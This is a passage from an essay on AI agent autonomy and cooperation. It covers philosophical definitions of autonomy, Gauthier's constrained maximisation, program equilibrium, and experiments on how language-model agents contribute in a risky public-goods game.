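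The taxi has executive autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal someone else set. Castelfranchi regards motivational autonomy, control over which goals one adopts, as the complete form. The thermostat and the tit-for-tat program have very little of either, since their designers fixed both the goal and the means. The frozen policy has some executive autonomy, because training rather than a person determined how it acts, and the Q-learner has more, because it can still find new ways to earn reward. Neither has motivational autonomy. The designer defines the reward, and the Q-learner cannot decide to pursue something else.

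Castelfranchi also distinguishes autonomy from other agents and autonomy from stimuli. Tit-for-tat has little of either kind, because its co-player can dictate its next move by making that move first. A program that always cooperates is independent of its co-player, but only because it ignores the co-player. Castelfranchi wants an agent between these two extremes, one that responds to what happens according to its own beliefs and goals. He describes a "double filter" against influence. The agent accepts information only if it is relevant and credible, and adopts another agent's goal only if doing so serves a goal of its own. Threats and promises can change what an agent has reason to do, but they cannot directly change what it believes. For example, Ann could threaten Bob into cooperating, and he could still believe that the division is unfair.

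An agent also depends on others when they control something it needs. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, argue that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can increase it by providing powers and resources. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can secure a payoff of 1 per round alone but needs the co-player's help to get 3. If the two agree to cooperate, each gives up the option to defect and gains access to the payoff of 3.

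Castelfranchi's slides include inborn goals among the possible origins of an agent's goals, so an agent can have motivational autonomy without choosing all its goals from scratch. This makes it harder to say why hunger counts as a person's own motive when a Q-learner's reward does not count as the Q-learner's. One difference is that a person can weigh hunger against other goals and decide to fast, while the Q-learner has a single reward and nothing to weigh it against.

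### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, make autonomy one of three criteria for being an agent. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

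Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, classifies several objects by what a video camera would show over 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous, because it keeps moving without a stimulus, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. Later, he considers a hospital thermostat at a level of abstraction that includes its inputs, state and output, and classifies it as interactive only.

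He adds that such a device would count as autonomous to an observer who could see only its colour, if the colour changed because of events the observer could not see. Tit-for-tat likewise counts as autonomous to someone who sees only its own moves, because it switches between cooperation and defection for no visible reason. Someone who sees both players' moves can tell that it is responding to its co-player. A system can therefore gain autonomy in this sense just because the observer knows less about it. Floridi answers that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and have to justify that purpose.

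His main example of adaptability is Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the defeat, and if it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the colours used. After enough games, Menace never loses.

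An observer who watches one game sees Menace choose moves but cannot see it learn. Over a series of games, the observer sees Menace change how it chooses moves, so at that level it is adaptable. But if the observer can also see the matchboxes and the operator's instructions, the apparent change in its rules is only a change in the number of beads, which follows fixed instructions. At that level, Floridi says, Menace is not adaptable.

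The same reasoning applies to a language model whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen. Such a model can still adapt to what it has seen in the current conversation, which is called in-context learning. Suppose it plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and at first cooperates whenever both players cooperated in the previous round. After several betrayals, it starts to defect in that same situation. The model has still followed one fixed strategy, because it computes every reply from the whole conversation so far, and it does so in the same way throughout. Its strategy appears to change only if an observer describes it as a response to the previous round alone.

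| What the observer takes into account | Frozen model in one conversation | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| **A single move** | No adaptation visible | No adaptation visible |
| **Moves over many rounds** | Adaptable | Adaptable |
| **Only the stored parameters or Q-values** | Fixed | Changing |
| **The whole program and everything it has stored** | Fixed rule | Fixed rule |

The last row shows that a fixed program produces the Q-learner's adaptation as well as the frozen model's, so this is not a reason to dismiss the model's. A more useful difference is how long the changes last. If the model starts a new conversation without the old text, it goes back to its original behaviour, while the Q-learner takes its table into the next game. A co-player who meets each of them in a single long game may not notice any difference.

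Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object that Floridi and Sanders give too little weight to the designer's view. If an agent is controlled by a table it cannot modify, the designer can see this even if users can't. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the designer fully responsible for what such an agent does, and think the designer keeps a strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the entire table. Floridi answers this kind of argument by saying that if tracing behaviour to its designer disqualified an agent, neuroscience might one day disqualify humans too. He also agrees that engineers remain responsible for what they design, so the two sides partly agree on responsibility.

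Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, offers the octopus's tentacle as a counterexample. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When the animal fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle meets all three criteria but is not an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. He thinks AI systems likewise make sense only in relation to the people and organisations that use them.

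The argument about octopus tentacles is strong if the criteria describe what a system is in itself, as Figà-Talamanca takes them to. It is weaker against Floridi's view that being an agent depends on the level of description, since a tentacle could then be an agent at one level and part of an octopus at another. But someone who accepts that reply cannot use the criteria to show that an AI system is an agent in the way a person is.

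### Beliefs, reasons and self-government

Philosophers usually require more than flexible behaviour for autonomy. *Moral Autonomy* distinguishes two traditions. For Kant, an agent is morally autonomous when it wills its own rules of action as universal law. Modern accounts of personal autonomy describe a person who is in charge of her life and chooses which of her desires to follow. Figà-Talamanca notes that other philosophers hold that even acting requires free will, consciousness or intentionality (having mental states that are about something, such as beliefs).

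The thermostat and the tit-for-tat program clearly fall short of this. Tit-for-tat doesn't represent whether the co-player meant to defect, and it can't evaluate whether retaliation is a good idea. The Q-learner comes a little closer because its estimates work somewhat like beliefs about an action's consequences, but it can't judge whether its reward is worth having. Freezing its policy doesn't add that ability. A frozen language model is a less clear case because it can state a reason for cooperating, but the statement alone doesn't establish that the reason led to the move.

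Some accounts of agency don't require reasoning but still exclude AI systems. Figà-Talamanca cites Jaeger's argument that even a bacterium acts to keep itself alive, while AI systems do not. Figà-Talamanca applies this even to a self-driving car that heads for a charging station when its battery runs low, because the software is programmed to preserve the car and preserves itself only as a side effect.

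From this perspective, the computing definitions can seem to measure only independence. The paper *Autonomy* reports a similar criticism from the AI researcher Luc Steels, who considers most robots automatic rather than autonomous. They run by themselves but cannot form and adapt their own behaviour while operating, so their designers still control them. A book chapter also titled *Autonomy* argues that calling an agent autonomous because it behaves flexibly does not identify anything inside the agent as the source of its autonomy.

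The criticism is fair if autonomy is defined as operating without intervention. Goodrich and colleagues largely accept it when they say that their thermostat needs no help but can do little. The criticism is less fair to Russell and Norvig, who reject independence from immediate control as too weak. It does not apply to motivational autonomy, which concerns the source of an agent's goals.

Floridi defends his criteria by arguing that nobody can easily observe another agent's mental states, so a workable test has to rely on behaviour. He also separates being the source of a good or bad action from deserving praise or blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life without being morally responsible, and parents correct small children long before they hold them responsible. These examples support his claim that an agent can do good or harm without understanding it, but they do not show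 that the dog chose to be good, and the philosophers' definition is meant to capture choice.

### Why the verdicts diverge

| Definition | Thermostat | Tit-for-tat program | Frozen policy | Agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operates without intervention** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Relies on its own experience** | No | No | Only on experience from training | Yes, increasingly |
| **Executive autonomy** | Very little | Very little | Some | More |
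| **Motivational autonomy** | No | No | No | No |
| **Interactive, autonomous and adaptable** | Not autonomous if its inputs are visible | Interactive only, if both players' moves are visible | Adaptable only if it adapts during play and the observer sees only its behaviour | All three over many rounds, if the program is hidden |
| **Beliefs, reasons and self-government** | No | No | No for a simple policy, unclear for a language model | No for a Q-learner |

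Much of the disagreement arises because people can direct an agent in different ways. The shop's pricing program from the earlier example operates without intervention once the manager leaves. If the engineer writes a learning rule instead of a pricing rule, the program begins to rely on its own experience. It still has no motivational autonomy, because its goal is still profit, which the owner chose.

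*Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* comments on an article that denied artificial systems genuine autonomy. It calls the article's conclusion sound but "a simple consequence of the definitions adopted". Many claims that a system is autonomous also follow from the definitions chosen. The choice still matters in practice because each definition helps to predict something different. An agent's fulfilment ratio indicates how often it will need help with a given goal. Whether it relies on its own experience suggests how it will cope when its co-players change, and its motivational autonomy determines whether someone else can redirect it by changing its goal.

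The tit-for-tat program cooperates without intervention, but it does not rely on its own experience, choose its goals or act for reasons. Having a fixed rule does not by itself rule out these forms of autonomy, since a person could consider the alternatives and freely choose to follow the same three-entry table.

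## Whether binding oneself to a cooperative rule is still choosing

Someone who promises to repay a loan gives up some of her later freedom, but most people would still say that she repays it by choice. Similarly, an agent with a fixed cooperative rule may have chosen all its moves in advance by adopting the rule, even if it decides nothing during play. This argument works only if the agent adopted the rule itself and had a reason to do so.

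### When a cooperative disposition pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that even self-interested people have a reason to adopt a cooperative rule. He compares two kinds of people who play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger. Straightforward maximisers always make the move that earns them the most, so they defect. Constrained maximisers cooperate when they expect the other person to cooperate, and otherwise defect.

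Constrained maximisers benefit because other people can partly see what they are like. Since there is only one round, they have no later retaliation to avoid. Gauthier calls people transparent if their intentions are completely visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks humans are fully transparent, but people predict each other well enough to be at least "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

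To work out when the disposition pays, set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 1 and the exploited cooperator's payoff at 0. Mutual cooperation pays each player u″ and mutual defection pays each u′, which is lower. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained maximiser manages to exploit her with probability q, and otherwise both defect. The average payoffs are then:

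constrained maximiser: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward maximiser: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Both kinds start from the payoff for mutual defection. Constrained maximisers add what they gain by cooperating with each other and subtract what they lose to exploiters, while straightforward maximisers add what they gain by exploiting. Constrained maximisers do better when rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

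p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

Suppose mutual defection yields 1/3, mutual cooperation yields 2/3, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is 1, so constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited if they are to do better than straightforward maximisers. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.45 and straightforward maximisers average 0.40. If q rises to 0.4, the averages are about 0.42 and 0.47, so constrained maximisers do worse. The required ratio is higher when fewer people share the disposition. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, it has to exceed 11.

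The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fit the formula if each is divided by 5, and the ratio of p to q then has to exceed 2.5 when half the population are constrained maximisers. Whatever the payoffs, the first term is greater than 1, because exploiting yields more than mutual cooperation. The disposition is therefore never advantageous for people who cannot tell the two kinds apart, since p and q are then equal and their ratio is 1. If nobody misjudges anyone, q is 0 and the disposition is advantageous as long as there are other constrained maximisers to meet.

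Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model. For example, Ann might correctly recognise Bob as a constrained maximiser while Bob mistakes her for a defector, which would leave her with 0. Franssen also argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers who do not choose rationally themselves. The formula treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. In the example above, if p is exactly three times q, constrained maximisers do better when they make up more than half the population and worse when they make up less. In a population consisting entirely of constrained maximisers or entirely of straightforward maximisers, nobody would therefore gain by being the first to change, so the population would stay as it is.

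### Why a good disposition may require a bad move

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest payoff one can practically get with similar people. Gauthier adds that once someone has the disposition, acting on it is also rational. Most critics attack that last step.

In David Hume's example, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but the neighbour expects no help in return, so they work alone and lose their harvests. With the usual payoffs, the first farmer would get 3 instead of 1 if his neighbour could trust him to return the favour, so he has a good reason to become trustworthy. But once his own corn is in, he can get 5 by staying at home, and it is not obvious why he should still act on his earlier reason.

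Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argues that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. He imagines a robber threatening a man to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, even though it causes him to act irrationally. His conduct under the drug is also a poor example of choice, since he chose only to take the drug.

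Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) casts doubt on whether people can adopt such dispositions. A billionaire will pay a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will reach her before the afternoon, and she can keep it without drinking. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hiring someone to make her drink. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and Kavka concludes that she cannot sincerely intend to. Hume's farmer has the same problem if he wants his neighbour to see that he honestly intends to help.

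Gauthier revised his answer to this problem. MacIntosh (2022) compares two versions with the received theory, under which an action is rational only if it helps to satisfy the agent's desires. In 1984 Gauthier held that an action can also be rational if intending to do it makes others act in the agent's favour. This covered promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate. In 1994 he still held this for promises but not for threats, because he now compared carrying out an intention with never having formed it. A farmer who returns the favour gets 3, which is better than the 1 he would have got without intending to return it. Someone who carries out a threat that failed to deter anyone is worse off than if she had never made it. By the same standard, the woman in Kavka's puzzle should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. By 2013 Gauthier had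 stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximisation.

Edward McClennen offers a more general reply, which he calls resolute choice. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argues that the standard theory of rational choice must allow for people's ability to coordinate with their future selves by following plans. He contrasts resolute people with sophisticated ones, who predict what they will want later and adopt only the plans they expect to carry out. A sophisticated farmer expects to stay at home tomorrow, so he has to leave a deposit with his neighbour or go without help. A resolute farmer gets the help without a deposit, because he plans to return the favour and does so unless he has since learned something that would have changed the plan. McClennen extends this reasoning in *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998).

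Critics can reply that the plan has served its purpose once the farmer's corn is in, so following it further is only habit. McClennen can answer that people who reconsider at every step do worse by their own standards. But this is another argument for being a resolute person, and Parfit could accept it while still calling the farmer's trip to his neighbour's field irrational. McClennen's answer works better as a defence of the claim that the farmer is still choosing, because the farmer knows he could stay at home, remembers why he made the plan, and goes to help, whereas the man who took the drug has lost the ability to reconsider.

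### Danielson's programs

The worry that a player will abandon an intention does not apply to a program whose code determines its move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore finds rules like constrained maximisation more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions a player forms during a game. The philosopher Peter Danielson takes this approach in *Artificial Morality* (1992).

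Danielson wrote his agents in the programming language PROLOG and let them read each other's strategies. They play only once. Philipps (1994) writes in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Danielson regards reciprocity in repeated games as a form of selfishness and therefore thinks moral behaviour has to prove itself where no future gain is possible.

If two programs can read each other, and each is written to predict the other's move and do the opposite, they may loop forever without making a move. A constrained maximiser that meets a copy of itself can get stuck in a similar way, because each must compute the other's move before making its own. Danielson wrote an approximate version that does cooperate with its copies.

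He also wrote a program called the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if its co-player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The table shows what each row program earns against each column program with the usual payoffs, and its average if it meets all four equally often.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
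|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Constant defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it exploits unconditional cooperators. Danielson's reasoning follows from Gauthier's. If the reason to cooperate is that it brings cooperation one would not otherwise get, there is no reason to cooperate with someone who will cooperate anyway. Philipps compares two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the customer bargains.

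Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that constrained maximisers indirectly help defectors by supporting the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit. In a population of constrained maximisers and unconditional cooperators, everyone earns 3. A defector who joins them earns 5 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each constrained maximiser, so it earns more than they do if more than half the population cooperates unconditionally. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out unconditional cooperators, much as win-stay, lose-shift does in a repeated game after an accidental defection.

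Philipps takes the argument seriously but finds its conclusion repellent when it concerns real people. Acting on it would be like a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes starve. In politics, it would mean getting rid of vulnerable people so that their attackers have no targets. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. At the very least, Gauthier needs a further reason to spare unconditional cooperators, because the payoffs alone do not justify sparing them.

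### Choosing a program as a move

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004. In his setup, each player of a game submits a program that reads the other player's program and then outputs a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each player chooses a program.

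The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the programs play only once. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games, showing that programs that read each other's code can sustain the same range of payoffs as patient players in a repeated game.

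CliqueBot is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two will defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs cooperate without needing identical code because they use mathematical logic to establish how their co-players will behave. DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its co-player will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

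Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for proofs for long enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the two copies can find the proof they need. DupocBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it behaves more like Gauthier's constrained maximiser than like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

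Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its co-player and copies its action. When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average. The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares this to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. A program that always defects against it gets an average payoff of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

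Agents often know less about each other than these programs do. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about their co-players. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in model populations where more successful programs spread. These results agree with Gauthier's formula, in which cooperation depends on the ability of constrained maximisers to recognise each other.

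Program equilibrium gives a clear sense in which adopting a rule is a choice, but the player who submits the program makes that choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes this kind of analysis as taking the perspective of principals who design policies. If a shop owner submits DupocBot to negotiate with a supplier, the owner has decided how to cooperate and DupocBot carries out the decision. If an AI system were free to pick the program, it would be the player, and its reasons for the choice would matter.

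The player must not be able to replace its program during an encounter. Otherwise it could wait for the other program to commit to cooperation and then switch to defection. But the player can still submit a different program for the next encounter. A rule can therefore be both binding and revisable, as long as the player can revise it only between encounters.

### Endorsing a rule

Harry Frankfurt's account of free action helps explain when a rule belongs to the agent that follows it. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting that desire to guide one's actions. Two people with an addiction may both take a drug, but one hates the craving that moves her, while the other endorses hers.

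Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He uses the example of Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so that the Sirens cannot lure him onto the rocks. Odysseus gives up his freedom to move because of his own view about which of his desires should guide his actions. On this account, an agent can express its autonomy by binding itself, even if it cannot undo the binding when tempted.

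But a designer could install both a cooperative rule and a tendency to endorse it. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) discusses Bartek Chomanski's example of programmers who build artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. The servants might reflect on their desires and endorse them, but the programmers have made it almost impossible for them to choose any other life.

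Alfred Mele raises the same problem with a human example. Beth is a philosopher who enjoys a varied life and works less than her dean would like. The dean fails to persuade her to change, so a team of scientists gives her the values of a hard-working colleague. Beth now works hard and endorses her new way of life, just as her colleague does. Mele argues that she is less autonomous than her colleague because of how she acquired her values. Frankfurt disagrees. He holds that if people identify with the motives behind their actions, it does not matter what caused those motives.

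Even if Mele is right about Beth, designed agents may still be autonomous. The scientists overrode the values Beth already had, whereas someone who designs a new agent has nothing to override. John Martin Fischer uses this difference to defend designed agents. In another of Mele's examples, Diana assembles a human zygote knowing it will grow into a rational man, Ernie, who will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. Fischer thinks Ernie can still be responsible for his actions, because his way of making decisions is his own.

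Gudmunsen argues against this with a stricter condition, under which someone does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what they do. Roughly, the causal source is the factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether the action happens. Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does, but ordinary parents are not the causal source of their child's actions, because chance and biology determine most of the child's traits. An upbringing may explain a few of the child's habits without undermining her autonomy in general. Gudmunsen concludes that all existing designed systems fail the condition, including those that learn by standard methods. An artificial agent might meet the condition if it evolved in a way its designer did not control.

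Under this condition, Beth would count as autonomous if an electrical field had changed her values in exactly the same way, because no other agent would have caused the change. Gudmunsen accepts this and compares the field to other kinds of luck, such as where someone is born. But this is hard to accept, because Beth would have had no more say in the change than when the scientists made it. If her lack of say was the problem, replacing the scientists with a field does not solve it.

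### A tit-for-tat program and a learner with the same rule

A tit-for-tat program meets none of these conditions for its rule to be its own. It never considered another rule, cannot revise the one it has, and has no higher-order desires with which to endorse it. Anatol Rapoport chose the rule by which his program cooperated in Axelrod's tournaments.

A Q-learner could learn the same rule, for example if it meets mostly constant defectors and some tit-for-tat players. (Two Q-learners would not stay with this rule against each other, since tit-for-tat is not among the three equilibria that Meylahn and Schäfer found.) Unlike Rapoport's program, the learner has tried the alternatives and kept the one that earned the most reward. While it is still learning, it can also revise the rule if its co-players change. It therefore has a degree of executive autonomy in how it pursues reward.

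The learner still does not endorse its rule in Frankfurt's or Dworkin's sense, because it has only one reward and cannot consider whether it should want that reward. It probably fails Gudmunsen's condition too, because its designer chose the reward and its co-players' behaviour determined which rule would earn the most. Tracing the rule to the co-players rather than to the designer does not make the learner more autonomous if those co-players are agents, as Ann was when she taught Bob to accept her terms.

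The learner also does not bind itself. It follows the rule only while its estimates favour cooperating, whereas a constrained maximiser keeps cooperating even when defecting would benefit it more. Someone could make the rule binding by freezing the learner's table, but then that person would be making the commitment, not the learner.

An AI system based on a language model might come closer, since it can compare rules, give reasons for preferring one and write a program that carries it out. But current models do not seem to hold firmly to a cooperative rule. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) find that the models' dispositions are not very "sticky", because reframing the task or suggesting a different role can change their behaviour dramatically. An agent that had bound itself to a rule should keep following it when only the framing changes.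 Perrault and Wilder also argue that very different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour. A model might value its co-player's success for its own sake, expect a favour in return or share the co-player's goals, and an observer who only sees it cooperate cannot tell which.

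## How tests tell a fixed habit of cooperating from a response to circumstances

A habit of cooperating and a considered decision to cooperate can look alike in self-play, where an agent is tested with copies of itself as co-players. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation likewise look the same until someone defects. Suppose six copies of a language model share a cost equally and avert a disaster. They may have weighed the cost against the danger, or they may split any cost equally without considering the danger. Both explanations predict the same success as long as the tester changes neither the danger nor the co-players.

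A group of agents can cooperate at a realistic average rate even if its members don't respond to circumstances as people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an experiment in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine language models and continued with the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the people. But on a grid-shaped network, cooperation rates varied less between individual agents than between people (a standard deviation of 0.07 against 0.17), and the agents also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' previous moves. The match in average cooperation is weak evidence that the model behaves like people, because the researchers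 chose the model for that match.

### A game in which cooperating is sometimes pointless

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the value of cooperating depends on a single probability, p. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player privately contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a single lottery is held for the whole group, and with probability p they all lose their remaining units.

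If each player pays a fair share of 20, the pool reaches 120 exactly and everyone keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). Any other total wastes money, either by overshooting the target or by paying towards a target that the group then misses. The two averages are equal when

40(1 − p) = 20

which gives p = 1/2. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing is worth 36 on average, so the group does better to accept the danger. At a risk of 90% it is worth only 4, and the group does better to pay.

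For a single player, the threshold is also one half if the other five pay their fair shares. She keeps 20 if she completes the target and averages 40(1 − p) if she pays nothing. If the others pay nothing, she should not pay either, because her 40 units cannot reach the target of 120. Above a risk of one half, the game therefore has equilibria in which the group reaches the target and another in which nobody pays. Some temptation to pay less remains unless disaster is certain, because a player who pays less than another in the same group earns more on average.

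When the risk p is 0, there is no danger to avert. Each unit paid costs the payer one unit and benefits no one else, so neither caution nor generosity can justify paying. The same is true of payments at any risk short of certainty once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it.

These cases matter because caution could explain steady payments at low risk. In a standard model of risk aversion, an amount of money w has value w^(1 − k), where k is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for someone more cautious. An agent prefers a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40 if 20^(1 − k) is at least 0.9 × 40^(1 − k), which requires a k of about 0.85 or more, a strong but possible level of risk aversion. At p = 0, the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40, and no level of risk aversion makes the 20 better.

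### Steady payments at every level of risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. In 550 games, six copies of one model played at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. In another 900 self-play games, they changed the prompt (the text a model receives before each move) or the sampling settings, or added questions about the game. In 1,000 games one model played with five scripted co-players, and in 1,500 two models shared a group. Each move came from a separate call that included the rules and the game's full history, so a model could adapt only through in-context learning.

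The table gives the average total each player paid in self-play, out of 40. The last three columns come from a prompt that drops words such as "disaster" and adds that the player cares only about its own final cash.

| Model | Original prompt, p = 0 | Original prompt, p = 0.1 | Original prompt, p = 0.9 | Own cash stated, p = 0 | Own cash stated, p = 0.1 | Own cash stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
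| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, every model except Grok paid about the fair share at all positive risk levels. Their average payments above and below the threshold differed by at most 0.2 units. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Huynh and colleagues use "default" to describe a contribution that stays nearly flat across risk levels under one prompt, without specifying what causes it.

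Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk. GPT-5.6 Luna did not, but its payments jumped to 20 at a risk of 10% and stayed there at higher risks, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to how large it was.

These defaults can produce very different results even when success rates are the same. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target every time, but Gemini players ended with an average of 20 units and Grok players with only 5. Grok's groups usually filled the pool by about round seven, and each player then paid in another 13 units. Qwen players paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then, in 95% of cases, paid nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of their 110 games reached the target, although all of them would have if every player had repeated its ninth-round move in the tenth. At a risk of 90%, Qwen players ended with an average of about 2.2 units, but they would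 have averaged 4 if they had never paid.

Some of this behaviour might come from the prompt. In the original prompt, the pool is a "climate account", the group "must" reach the target, and two hints suggest paying 2 per round. Deleting both hints did not significantly reduce any model's average payment, and it raised Qwen's from 18.4 to 34.8. Qwen's groups then always succeeded, but its players ended up with about half as much money. Most payments at p = 0 continued after the moral and alarming words were removed.

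Stating the goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at p = 0, though they still paid the fair share at a risk of 10%. Only Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk. This suggests that Luna's steady payments under the original prompt reflected a choice of what to aim for when no goal was specified, more than an inability to weigh the risk.

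Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target would bring more money on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%, and their answers changed correctly with the risk. Yet players given these questions paid 20.1 units at a risk of 10% and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that paying nothing was better, even at a risk of 90%, but still paid 18 units.

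The mismatch is striking but does not prove that the models knew the best response and ignored it. To answer the question, they only had to compare two outcomes they were given, whereas a player choosing a move has to predict what the others will do. A very cautious agent could also answer correctly about averages and still prefer the safe 20. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at p = 0, where caution could not have explained a mismatch.

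### Co-players that do not adapt

Scripted co-players make it possible to calculate the best response exactly. In these games the five others always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or paid the allowed amount closest to the group's last average. If the others always pay 0, the target is out of reach, and if they always pay 4, they reach it on their own, so the best response to either is to pay nothing. No model did this in any game. A model earned the maximum possible in 186 of the 1,000 games, but in all of them the fair share of 20 was a best response and the model paid exactly that.

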